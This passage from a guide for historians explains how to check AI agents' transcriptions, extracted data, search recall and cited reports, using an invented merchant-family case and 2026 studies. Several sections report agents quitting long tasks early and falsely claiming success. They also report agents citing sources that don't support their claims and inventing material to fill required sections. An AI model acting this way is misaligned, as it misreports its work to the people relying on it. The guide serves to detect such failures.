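- accounts with 20 or more in the shillings column, or 12 or more in the pence column (a pound had 20 shillings, and a shilling had 12 pence)
- transcriptions that are much shorter or longer than others of the same kind, because the model may have stopped early or started repeating itself

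These tests miss any wrong value that is possible. The £43 and the 1783 in program B's line would both pass.

A flagged value may be an accurate transcription of a clerk's mistake, so the agent should report flagged values without changing them. Otherwise it might replace an impossible date with one that is possible but wrong, which the test would no longer detect.

### Totals and cross-checks inside the source

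Many sources contain information that a program can use to check the rest of the transcription. Suppose an account lists payments of £48, £17 and £35, with a total of £100. If the model reads £48 as £43, the payments add up to £95. If a list ends with the number of people on it, the program can detect an added name. It can also flag a letter whose date of receipt is earlier than its date of writing.

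The transcribed payments are best added up in a separate program after the transcription, because a model given the total might adjust a payment to fit. Comparing totals also misses errors that cancel each other out, and it flags a correct transcription if the clerk added incorrectly.

Checking the day of the week catches some wrong dates, but not all. If a letter says "Saturday 3 May" and the table gives the year as 1785, the program can reject the year, because that 3 May was a Tuesday. But it can't distinguish 1783 from 1788, because 3 May was a Saturday in both years.

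Blevins used Claude Code and spot checks to look for mistakes in his mail tables, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had transcribed. He corrected 12 to 15 values in nearly 8,000 records. These corrections affected less than 0.2% of the records, but the actual error rate could be higher because his checks may have missed some mistakes. Blevins says he didn't analyse the error rate rigorously.

### Comparing two models

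When two models transcribe a word differently, at least one of them must be wrong. Humphries used this to find errors in Gemini 3 Pro's transcription of his 10,060 words. It had 139 errors, not counting those in capitals and punctuation. He compared it with transcriptions by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and flagged every place where either of them differed from it.

This produced 374 flags, covering about 4% of the text. They included 106 of the 139 errors (76%), and correcting those reduced the WER to 0.33%. Humphries has since built the method into his transcription program, ArchivePearl, so these results come from the developer.

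The method would be practical for the Pascoes. If the agent has found 570 letters averaging 250 words, the comparison would produce about 5,300 flags at the same rate. Checking them at ten seconds each would take about 15 hours, which the historian could reduce by checking only names, dates and sums.

The comparison's main weakness is that it can't detect errors the models share. In Humphries's test, all three models made the same mistake in 33 places. If each model had misread 1.4% of the words independently, all three would have been wrong about the same word only once in about 380,000 words. The models evidently make many of the same predictions about what a text should say. In about a third of the shared errors, they corrected a spelling, such as writing "Moose" for "Mooss". Another third were mostly page numbers and words on damaged parts of the page, and three were misread dates or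 numbers. Humphries considers the remaining errors insignificant, which seems fair for the spellings, but a wrong date could matter a great deal.

Models from different companies are probably the better choice, because they are less likely to share errors. This isn't always possible, though. One of Humphries's readers found that no other model could match Gemini on Polish handwriting, and had to compare two versions of Gemini instead. For typed or printed pages, adding an older OCR program might help. Gardella and colleagues found that one such program, DocTR, didn't correct spelling the way the language models did. They suggest that the two kinds of software may make errors in different places, but they haven't yet confirmed this. DocTR also made more recognition errors, so it would produce more false alarms.

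The historian should keep both transcriptions, because if the software merges them into one text, as in the New Mexico project, that text no longer shows where they disagree. Asking a second model to correct the first is less reliable than it used to be. Humphries found that the newest models introduce about as many errors as they fix. Gemini's corrections helped with the medieval court records, presumably because there were many more errors to fix, but made the transcription of one case worse.

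### Comparing each field with the reference set

The earlier checks find possible errors, but they don't measure how many there are. For that, the historian needs a randomly drawn reference set, coded from the page images. Field-level accuracy is the share of entries in one column that match the reference answers. These invented results are for 100 letters:

| Field | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Year written | 97 |
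| Place | 96 |
| Full date written | 90 |
| All people named | 82 |

The average of about 91% is of little use. The year column may be good enough for a chart of letters per year, if a larger sample confirms the result, but the list of people isn't good enough for a study of who traded with whom. For transcriptions, Gardella and colleagues similarly recommend marking the names, dates and other important facts in the reference text and scoring them separately.

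The historian has to decide beforehand what counts as a match, for example whether "Jn Pascoe" matches "John Pascoe". It also helps to count entries the agent invented, such as a date for an undated letter, separately from entries it missed, such as "not stated" for a letter that has a date. Missed entries are easier to repair, because the historian can check all the "not stated" rows.

This check misses errors too rare to appear in the sample and errors that the coders also make, such as reading "Mooss" as "Moose". It also doesn't correct the other 470 letters.

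### How errors change later results

Errors in a table can distort any analysis that uses it. Suppose the model labels each letter as a complaint or not, and the historian compares how many casks the two groups of customers bought the following year. The customers who complained really bought ten casks fewer on average. If a random fifth of each group belongs in the other, the groups look more alike than they are, and the measured difference is only

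10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 casks.

Errors that follow a pattern can make two groups look different when they are not. Suppose a quarter of the letters are complaints in both the 1780s and the 1790s, but the 1790s letters are faded, so the model misses two in five of the complaints in them. A chart of the results will show complaints falling from 25% to 15% of letters.

Ferrara warns that the usual standard errors may not reveal this bias. They measure uncertainty from sampling, so a large table can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value. He cites studies in which changing the prompt or the model changed the size of a result, and sometimes turned a positive effect into a negative one. He therefore suggests repeating the analysis with different prompts and models. It is a good sign if the result stays the same, but the models could share an error.

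He also describes a test of whether a model's labels depend on the right part of the text. For the Pascoes, the historian would remove the complaining sentences from some letters and run the model again. If it still labels most of those letters as complaints, it must be relying on something else, such as who wrote them.

### Correcting a result with a hand-coded sample

The historian can correct for the errors without finding every one. Suppose the model labels 30% of the 570 letters as complaints, or 171 letters. People then code a random sample of 100. The model labelled 31% of that sample as complaints, but the people label only 26%. The model's share is therefore five percentage points too high in the sample, and the historian subtracts this from its share for all the letters:

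0.30 − (0.31 − 0.26) = 0.25

The corrected estimate is 25%, or about 142 letters. In general, for *N* letters with a coded sample of *n*,

corrected share = (1/*N*) Σ *mᵢ* − (1/*n*) Σ (*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*)

Here *mᵢ* is 1 if the model labels letter *i* as a complaint and 0 otherwise, and *hᵢ* is defined the same way for the human label. The first sum covers all the letters, and the second only the sample.

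The sample probably contained slightly more complaints than the whole collection, since the model found 31% in the sample and 30% in the collection. The historian could ignore this difference and use the people's 26%, but correcting for it can make the estimate more precise if the model and the people usually agree.

Suppose the model and the people disagree on nine of the 100 letters. The model wrongly labels seven as complaints and misses two, which gives the difference of five. The 95% confidence interval is then about 19% to 31%, compared with 17% to 35% for the people's answers alone. (Both intervals are slightly too wide because they don't account for the sample being more than a sixth of the letters.) If they disagreed on 35 letters, with 20 false complaints and 15 missed ones, the corrected estimate would still be 25%, but the interval would be about 13% to 37%. With more than about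 19 disagreements in this example, using the people's answers alone would be better.

The same method works for other results, such as the difference in casks. Ferrara takes it from work by Ludwig and colleagues. The historian runs the analysis on the sample twice, once with the model's labels and once with the people's, and subtracts the difference from the result for all the letters:

corrected result = model's result for all − (model's result for sample − people's result for sample)

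For regressions, which estimate how one variable changes with others, Ferrara points to formulas and standard errors by Battaglia and colleagues, available in the software package ValidMLInference.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The sample is random. Letters that the historian picked because two models disagreed about them won't do, because they contain too many errors. A stratified sample needs weights.
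- The people's labels are correct. If they also mistake reports of storm damage for complaints, the error stays in the result.
- The sample wasn't used to improve the prompt. Otherwise the correction will probably be too small.
- The model's labels for the sample come from the same run as the others. A new version of the model might make different errors.

The correction also applies only to the result as a whole. It doesn't identify which 29 or so letters to take off the list of complaints, and it can't be used for each decade separately. If the model overcounts complaints by two points in the 1780s and by eight in the 1790s, subtracting five from both would leave a false increase of six points. To compare the decades, the historian would need a random sample from each.

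## Checking that nothing was skipped or missed

Checks on transcriptions and data fields cover only the documents the agent found. A letter about the Pascoes can be missing from the selection because the agent never opened the page, or because it read the page and rejected it. A short program can list nearly all the unopened pages. Finding relevant pages among the rejected ones takes a person many hours, and the result is only an estimate.

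### A ledger with one row per page

The specification for the invented job already asks for a list of all frames with a status for each. This list can serve as a ledger if a script compares it with an inventory, which a program makes directly from the image folder before the run. Counting the rows isn't enough, because 40,000 rows could consist of 39,600 different frames and 400 duplicates. The script should match the two lists by reel and frame number, and report:

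- frames in the inventory that have no row in the ledger
- rows for frames that don't exist
- frames with two rows or no status
- frames marked "yes" or "uncertain" that have no transcription

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) made similar checks in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, when models screened 1,131 records for a literature review. The researchers gave each record a permanent identifier, then checked the output for missing or duplicated identifiers, missing decisions and malformed rows.

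Two problems can remain even when the inventory and the ledger match perfectly. If a download failed at frame 700 of a reel, both will list 700 frames, so the historian should also compare the totals with the archive's own list of reels. The agent may also have filled in rows for frames it never opened. The best protection against this is a program that goes through the inventory, gives the model one frame at a time, and writes the row itself when the answer arrives.

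### Agents that stop early

Humphries notes in Generative History that Claude Cowork tends to stop long tasks before finishing them. He gives no figures, but several studies from 2026 do.

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks of different sizes. The agents completed an average of 90.4% of the required parts on the smallest tasks, but only 46.8% on the largest, which were about 16 times the size. Of the failed runs on the largest tasks in which the agent submitted a final answer, 54% had completed less than a quarter of the work and used less than half of the permitted tool calls. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 of 81 required pages and submitted its answer with 90% of its allowance left. When the harness asked it to confirm, it submitted again. The largest tasks involved about a million tokens of tool use, whereas the microfilm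 could take 20 million.

This is partly because most harnesses let the model decide when a run is over. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 agent frameworks and found that 13 rely on a signal from the model. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, a run ends when the model produces text of the expected type without calling a tool. A progress report such as "Reels 1 to 10 are finished, and I'll start reel 11 next" could therefore end the search. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a model that wrote a hypothesis for a research task, announced that it was stopping, and waited for its next instruction. It had worked for about a minute and hadn't run any experiments.

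An agent's final report won't necessarily reveal that it skipped or missed something. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases of helping patients to get care. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished, and 21% because it reached the limit on actions. Of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed success, 32% came from incomplete runs.

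*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a rule that an agent may stop only if it has evidence that the work is complete. In 66 runs that started with some of the work missing, agents following the rule never stopped too early, while agents without it did so in 40 of 66. But agents following the rule recovered from the gap in only 18 of their 66 runs, and the rule also had a drawback.

On the microfilm job, the ledger provides this evidence. The script can list the frames without a row and restart the agent on them until every frame has one. Trying another harness may also help. When Liu and colleagues reran 50 finance tasks with the same model in Codex, the success rate rose from 18% to 84%, although they changed several parts of the setup at once.

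### Recall and precision

An agent can fill in a complete ledger without reading every page carefully. When Figalová and colleagues gave models all 1,131 records at once, the models kept 66% to 67% of the studies that belonged in the review. In batches of about 100 records, the same models kept 77% to 83%. The outputs from the larger uploads were complete enough to use, so the structural checks alone would not have revealed the difference. The study doesn't prove that batch size was the cause, but using small batches is an easy precaution.

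These percentages measure recall (the share of relevant items selected), which can be low even when precision (the share of selected items that are relevant) is high. Suppose the agent flags 600 pages of the microfilm, and the historian reads all of them and finds that 570 concern the Pascoes. Precision is 95%.

Recall also depends on how many relevant pages are among the 39,400 that the agent didn't flag. Recall is 95% if there are 30 and about 10% if there are 5,000, but precision is 95% in both cases.

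Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no amount of checking inside the selection can show that nothing relevant was missed, so someone has to read some of the rejected pages. They argue that even if every page outside the selection were relevant, the historian's judgements on the 600 flagged pages would be exactly the same, so no calculation based on those judgements can rule this out.

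### Sampling the rejected pages

In document review for lawsuits, a random sample of the discarded documents is called an elusion test. Suppose the historian draws 1,000 of the 39,400 unflagged pages at random and finds two about the family. The estimates are

missed pages = 2/1,000 × 39,400 ≈ 79

recall = 570 / (570 + 79) ≈ 88%.

Reading the sample takes nearly 17 hours at a minute a page, and the estimate is still imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 missed pages to about 284, so recall could be anywhere from 67% to 98%. This is the exact binomial interval, which is more cautious than the Wilson interval when there are so few cases. With one relevant page in the sample, estimated recall would have been 94%, and with three it would have been 83%.

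The sample gives a weak estimate because relevant pages are rare. The historian spends almost all of the 17 hours on pages that have nothing to do with the Pascoes, and the estimate depends on the two that do. Even a sample with no relevant pages wouldn't show that the agent had found everything. The table shows how many random pages the historian would have to read, without finding a relevant one, to support a given level of recall.

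| Recall to show | Missed pages allowed | Pages to read, with none relevant | Hours at one minute a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 142 | 820 | 14 |
| 90% | 63 | 1,800 | 30 |
| 95% | 30 | 3,600 | 60 |
| 98% | 11 | 8,700 | 145 |

If the agent had missed more pages than the table allows, a sample of this size would include at least one of them 95% of the time. In practice the historian should plan for larger samples, because even a good search usually misses some pages and the sample may include one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no audit that must work for every possible collection can use far fewer pages.

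If the two missed pages lead to a better definition and a second run, the new selection needs a fresh sample, as any revised version does.

### Looking where missed pages are likely

The historian can find more of the missed pages by sampling likely places more heavily. Suppose a program picks out 3,400 unflagged pages that are next to a flagged page, mention Falmouth or are marked unreadable. The historian reads 500 of these and finds ten about the Pascoes, then reads 500 of the other 36,000 and finds none. The estimate is

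10/500 × 3,400 + 0/500 × 36,000 = 68 missed pages.

Treating the 1,000 pages as one random sample would give an estimate of 394 missed pages, which is far too high. The ten missed pages may also show why the agent missed them, for example because they refer only to "the house at Falmouth". However, the 500 ordinary pages are too few to rule out as many as 215 more missed pages in the rest of the film. Heavier sampling is better for finding and fixing mistakes than for proving that few remain.

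A test with known items takes much less reading. The historian may know of 50 relevant letters on the film from the footnotes of published studies, and can withhold that list from the agent. If the agent flags 44 of them, its recall on the list is 88%, with an interval of 76% to 94%, which is narrower than the interval from the 1,000 random pages. But historians tend to cite letters that are easy to find and read, so the agent may do worse on the others.

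If the historian doesn't know of enough letters, they can plant some in the image folder, such as pages from another collection that meet the same definition. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also describe tests with altered versions of known items. For the microfilm, these could be artificially faded copies, although they would test only the kinds of damage the historian thought of. The historian needs to remove the planted pages before anyone counts or quotes the results.

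### Comparing two searches

A second search can both find missed pages and help to estimate how many are left. Suppose it finds 500 relevant pages, of which 450 are among the 570 that the first search found. If the two searches are independent, the 500 pages are like a random sample of all the relevant pages on the film. The first search found 450 of those 500, so its estimated recall is 90%. The estimated total is

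570 × 500 / 450 ≈ 633.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The historian now has 620 different pages about the Pascoes, and the estimate suggests there are about 13 more that neither search found. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (2025) cites work that uses a related formula, Chao's estimator, to decide when to stop reviewing documents.

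The method fails when both searches tend to miss the same pages. Suppose another 67 pages refer to the family only as "the house at Falmouth", so both searches miss them. There are then 700 relevant pages, but the overlap is still 450 and the estimate is still 633. The historian would report 90% recall when the true figure is 81%.

This appears to have happened in Figalová and colleagues' review, where people verified that 316 of the records were eligible. Applying the formula to their counts gives very different results for two pairs of searches.

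| Pair of searches | Found by both | Found by one only | Found by neither | Estimated total | Verified total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 247 | 14 and 15 | 40 | 277 | 316 |
| One researcher and a team of assistants | 212 | 50 and 48 | 6 | 321 | 316 |

The overlap between the two GPT-5.4 runs suggests that the first had a recall of 94%, but it found only 83% of the verified records. The two runs made similar mistakes, so they agreed too often. The estimate from the two human searches was close to the verified total, but that total is incomplete. It includes only records that at least one of the four searches kept and whose full text the researchers could obtain. Any eligible study that all four searches rejected would make both estimates too low.

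The same counts can help in choosing a second search. Together, the two GPT-5.4 runs found 276 of the 316 records, the researcher and the first GPT-5.4 run found 307, and the researcher and the assistants found 310. For the microfilm, the second search should therefore use a different model or method, or be done by a person, without access to the first search's results. A program that searches the transcribed text for names would be a useful comparison with an agent that reads the page images.

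### Recall depends on who judges relevance

Parties to lawsuits often have to hand over the relevant documents they hold, so lawyers have long measured recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a comparison on 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid industry records. An expert had judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. A generative AI tool had identified 64 of them, a recall of 87.7% (interval 77.9% to 94.2%). A machine-learning tool with human reviewers had a recall of 64.4%.

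The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that generative AI did better. The machine-learning figure counted only documents that junior lawyers had also judged relevant, while nobody had filtered the generative AI tool's selection. With the lawyers' filter applied to both, recall was 59.5% for the generative AI tool and 64% for the machine-learning tool. Without the filter, it was 88% and 97%, although reviewing enough documents to reach 97% would probably cost too much. Historians who compare published recall figures should check that they cover the same steps.

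The filter had such a large effect because the people disagreed. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the lawyers considered relevant. Even one person's judgements can vary. Cormack and Grossman cite an earlier study in which a state archivist judged the same documents twice. Agreement, measured as the number of documents selected both times divided by the number selected at least once, was 0.81 for documents under a legal hold, 0.60 for public records and 0.64 for restricted records.

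Suppose a historian selects 100 pages in March and 100 in June, and 75 pages are on both lists. Together the lists contain 125 different pages, so agreement is 75/125, or 0.6. A search that found exactly the March pages would have a recall of only 75% against the June list. The historian should therefore settle doubtful cases and update the written definition before calculating recall, and should state who judged the sample.

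### Results from systematic reviews

Researchers who write systematic reviews try to find every study on a question, which usually means screening thousands of titles and abstracts. In Figalová and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 found the most eligible studies of any model, 83.9%, but it kept 57% of the records for someone to read in full. The lead researcher found 82.9% and the assistants 82.3%, while keeping only 42% to 45% of the records. A person searching the microfilm by hand would probably miss some pages too, so it would be unfair to compare the agent with a perfect reader.

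Other results depend heavily on the collection. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small model on one review's human decisions. The model found 91% of the relevant records among 8,277 studies. One review in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) had 7,741 abstracts but included only 71 studies. Most models were good at rejecting irrelevant abstracts but poor at finding those 71. Overall accuracy was still high because nearly all the abstracts were irrelevant.

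Systematic reviewers also use sampling to decide when to stop reading. Their software ranks the records by likely relevance and the reviewers read from the top, so relevant records become rarer as they go. But a long run of irrelevant records could just mean that the software ranks one type of study too low. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a rule by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen that uses a statistical test to decide whether the reviewers have found a chosen share of the relevant records (the recall).

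Figalová and colleagues conclude that a model shouldn't exclude records on its own in a review like theirs, where missing a study is a serious error and deciding eligibility takes judgement. They recommend using models to do extra screening, rank records or identify uncertain cases. For the Pascoes, that would mean keeping the list of pages the agent rejected and treating those rejections as provisional, especially if the article will claim that the family never traded with a particular port.

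### Records outside the search

Even if the agent finds every relevant page on the 40 reels, it will miss any that were never filmed. Usually nobody knows what share of the surviving documents was filmed. If the reels hold half of those about the Pascoes, an agent with 88% recall on the film finds 44% of what survives.

In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, Finn and Khosrowi examine chatbots that answer questions from archives such as those of the European Parliament. These chatbots can use only the documents that an archive chose to digitize. Institutions had already decided what to record and keep, and some of what survived did so by chance. Finn and Khosrowi argue that digitization often makes existing gaps worse, including the absence of marginalized groups, because users then concentrate on what is online. Poor description can have a similar effect, since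 a historian may never ask for a box that the finding aid lists only as "miscellaneous accounts".

Documents sometimes refer to letters that are missing from the agent's selection. If a merchant replies to "yours of the 28th ult." and the selection has no letter of that date, the agent may have missed it, or it may be unfilmed or lost. The agent can list all such references so that the historian can look for the letters on the film and in the archive's catalogue. The list won't include letters that no surviving document mentions. So if the search finds no trade between the family and a port, the article should say that none appears in the records searched, and name those records, rather than say there was none.

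## Checking a written report against its sources

A report can misrepresent its sources even if the search found every relevant page and the transcriptions are perfect. To catch such errors, the historian has to compare each claim in the report with the documents. The 3,000-word report on the Pascoes might contain 200 claims. At three minutes each, checking them all would take ten hours, less time than reading 1,000 rejected pages.

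### Splitting the report into claims

A claim is a statement that can be true or false on its own, and one sentence often contains several. For example, "The war with France ended the firm's trade with Lisbon in 1793" contains two claims, that the trade ended in 1793 and that the war caused this, and the evidence may support only one of them.

It helps to sort the claims into four types, because each needs a different kind of check:

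- A quotation has to match the page image word for word.
- A fact, such as who paid whom, has to be in the cited document.
- A calculation has to give the same result when someone repeats it.
- An interpretation, such as a cause, a motive or a statement about what was usual, has to fit the documents as a whole.

The specification asks the agent for a list of claims with sources before it writes the report. That list is a good starting point, but the agent may add or strengthen claims as it writes, so the historian should also split the final text into individual claims.

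Claims without a citation need checking too. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes ReportBench, a test that compares cited statements with their sources and looks up uncited ones on the web. The web won't help much with unpublished letters, so an uncited claim about the Pascoes must be sourced or removed.

### Four tests on one paragraph

The historian then asks four questions about each claim:

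1. Does the source exist?
2. Does the cited passage support the claim?
3. Is the claim no stronger than the passage?
4. Did the agent leave out evidence against it?

Suppose the invented report contains this paragraph:

> In 1787 John Pascoe told a Lisbon merchant that he had "sold the whole of your wine" (reel 14, frame 1203). The next year the firm paid £48 for 12 casks, or £4 a cask (reel 9, frame 412). It always gave Falmouth innkeepers credit (reel 22, frame 87). The war with France ended its trade with Lisbon in 1793 (reel 31, frame 640).

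The four sentences contain six claims.

| Claim | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pascoe wrote that he had "sold the whole of your wine" | Quotation | Fails test 1. A reel has only 1,000 frames, and the words aren't in any transcription. |
| The firm paid £48 for 12 casks in 1788 | Fact | Fails test 2. The frame reads "Paid Jn Pascoe £48 for 12 casks", so Pascoe received the money. |
| The price was £4 a cask | Calculation | Passes, although it is the price the firm charged. |
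| The firm always gave innkeepers credit | Interpretation | Fails test 3. The letter gives one innkeeper three months to pay. |
| The Lisbon trade ended in 1793 | Fact | Fails test 4. A letter of 1793 does report the end of the trade, but a customs entry on reel 36 has the *Marigold* arriving from Lisbon with wine in 1795. |
| The war was the cause | Interpretation | Passes as the firm's own explanation in 1793. |

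The second claim is the easiest to miss, because the name, the sum, the number of casks and the year all match the document. Only the direction of the payment is wrong. The corrected paragraph, with the same references for the claims that survive, is less dramatic:

> In 1788 John Pascoe received £48 for 12 casks, or £4 a cask. The firm gave at least one Falmouth innkeeper three months to pay. In 1793 it blamed the war for the end of its trade with Lisbon, but the *Marigold* brought wine from there again in 1795.

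### What a script can check

A script can do most of the first test by looking up every reel and frame in the inventory, and every shelfmark (the code that identifies an item in an archive) in the archive's catalogue. A shelfmark can exist but belong to a different document from the one cited, so the script should also compare the date and title.

A script can also search the transcriptions for each quotation, ignoring line breaks. A person still has to check each match against the image, in case the transcription is wrong. Quotations with omissions need particular care, because a script that looks for the two halves separately will pass "we have … sold the wine" when the letter reads "we have not sold the wine".

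A script can repeat a calculation from the table. The historian still has to decide whether it was the right calculation, for example whether the total should include casks that the *Marigold* carried for other merchants.

The second and third tests need a reader. A script can flag names and numbers in a claim that are missing from the cited passage, but it would not flag the £48 payment. Models can also compare claims with passages, though they make errors too.

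### How often agents' citations fail

Most published measurements concern web sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten models and agents cited. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so those pages probably never existed. The rate of such links was 10.7% for the two agents that write long research reports and 4.8% for models that answer after a simple search.

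In a second test with three models and questions from 32 fields, theology had the most dead links (11.4%) and business the fewest (5.4%). When the models could use a link-checking script and replace failed links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. But the script couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it or required payment.

A link that opens may still not support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave research questions to 14 models and asked of each citation whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

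| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicked on a few of these links would mostly find real pages on the right subject and might well stop checking, even though about half of GPT-5.4's claims would lack support.

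The last column doesn't show how many claims were false. A model judged the claims, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements, and it marked any claim it was uncertain about as unsupported. The relevance check used only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact check did too, it would have missed any support further down.

Onweller and colleagues also found that more searching made the citations worse. As they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think the models mix up facts when combining too many sources. The longer searches may also have led to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Either way, an agent that has read 40,000 pages needs at least as much checking as one that has read ten.

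### Where the errors enter

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors through three open-source systems in which several agents share the work. Some search, others take notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, and distinguished four kinds of error:

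- Nothing in the material fully supports the sentence.
- The sentence relies on a note that had no citation.
- The agent had a citation but dropped it.
- The agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all of them.

The agents made few mistakes when they condensed one document at a time. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the extracts from single documents contained a mistake, compared with 62% of the sentences that summarized all the results of a search. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes.

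Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and giving it extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes, raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about five percentage points. The gain is small, but the same precautions would take the historian almost no effort. The agent should write the Pascoe report from the transcriptions, with reel and frame numbers attached, rather than from its own summaries.

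A claim can also be true and still have the wrong source. An agent may know from its training that mail ships sailed from Falmouth to Lisbon, and cite a Pascoe letter that doesn't mention them. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with linked questions about computer science papers, checking whether agents that answered correctly had opened the figures and tables the answer depended on. The best model's accuracy on the harder set was 29.23%, and agents often connected answers to the wrong figure or relied on memory.

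### The Kosmos reports

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset and reads the scientific literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites code or a publication. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025, *Kosmos*) asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports. The scientists repeated the analysis or searched the literature themselves, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos cited.

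| Kind of statement | Accurate | Number | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71% to 86% |

The numbers in the third column are those that fit the published percentages, and the intervals are Wilson intervals. Synthesis statements, which interpret results or combine them with the literature, were the least accurate, but there were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

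The scientists noted that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong, which the third test checks for. Mitchener and colleagues think it often mistakes a statistically significant result for a scientifically important one. In the Pascoes' case, the equivalent mistake would be treating a customer as important because the name appears in many letters, when most of those letters are reminders about one small debt.

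The developer ran this study and chose the reports, and Kosmos dates from 2025, so the rates may not apply to other systems. They also measure whether statements were accurate, not whether the citations supported them. They still give an idea of how much checking remains. A Kosmos report contains three or four accounts of discoveries with about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims in all. At 79.4% accuracy, 15 to 21 of them would be wrong, and the reader wouldn't know which. If the historian has time to check only some claims closely, the quotations and references should come first, because they have to be right in any case, followed by the interpretations.

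### Finding evidence the report left out

The fourth test is the hardest because the missing evidence isn't in the report or in the documents it cites. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to compare conflicting sources among agents' errors. An agent may instead rely on the source it found first or the most prominent one.

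The historian can start with the data table. To check the claim that the Lisbon trade ended in 1793, they can search for later rows with Lisbon in the place column, which would turn up the customs entry from 1795. The report is also worth searching for words such as "always", "never", "only", "first" and "ended", since one document can refute a claim that uses them.

Claims about motives and causes are harder to turn into a search. For these, the historian could give a second agent the claim and the transcriptions, but not the report, and ask for the strongest evidence against the claim. A person would then read what the agent finds. The list of uncertain pages is also worth checking, because an agent that couldn't tell which Pascoe a letter meant may have left the letter out of the argument.

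Yu and colleagues also describe agents that invent material to fill a required part of a report. The rubric for the Pascoe report requires a comparison of the 1780s with the 1790s. If only a few letters survive from the 1790s, the agent may fill that part with general knowledge about wartime trade. The instructions should allow the agent to write that there are too few documents for a comparison.

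### What HistBench tests

*On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes HistBench, a set of 414 questions for testing AI on historical research. More than 40 contributors, from research assistants to professors, wrote the questions, which involve 29 languages and draw on sources such as manuscripts, inscriptions, maps and recordings. One shows a deed from early 18th-century New England and asks how a man named in it was connected to the sachem (a Native American leader) who conveyed the land. Another gives three lines of Greek and asks which papyrus they come from.

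The questions include 306 with a short exact answer, such as a name or date, and 108 that are multiple choice. Qiu and colleagues removed questions that more than two existing models could answer without the source material. A model judged whether each answer was correct, and the people who wrote the questions reviewed a random sample of 100. To exclude lucky guesses, they accepted an answer only if its sources were accurate and its reasoning supported it.

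| System, with web search | Correct |
|---|---|
| HistAgent, best of two attempts | 36.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 32.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 30.7% |
| HistAgent, first attempt | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |

HistAgent is Qiu and colleagues' system, which adds tools for handwriting, translation and literature searches to GPT-4o. The tools clearly helped, but o3 without them did better than HistAgent's first attempt. All of these models are from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. o3 answered 43% of the questions in the most difficult category but only 18% in the easiest, so a question's difficulty for historians may not match its difficulty for a model.

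Even a perfect score would leave much of the Pascoe report untested. A short-answer question such as "Who signed this receipt?" comes with its source, or at least with the assurance that an answer exists. To answer "Why did the Pascoes trade less in the 1790s?", a historian first has to establish that they did trade less, and that the fall isn't just a gap in the surviving letters. Two competent historians could then weigh the war, the family's debts and the death of a partner differently. Their answers wouldn't match exactly, but a reader could still judge which dealt better with the contrary evidence.

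### Archival assistants and "instant history"

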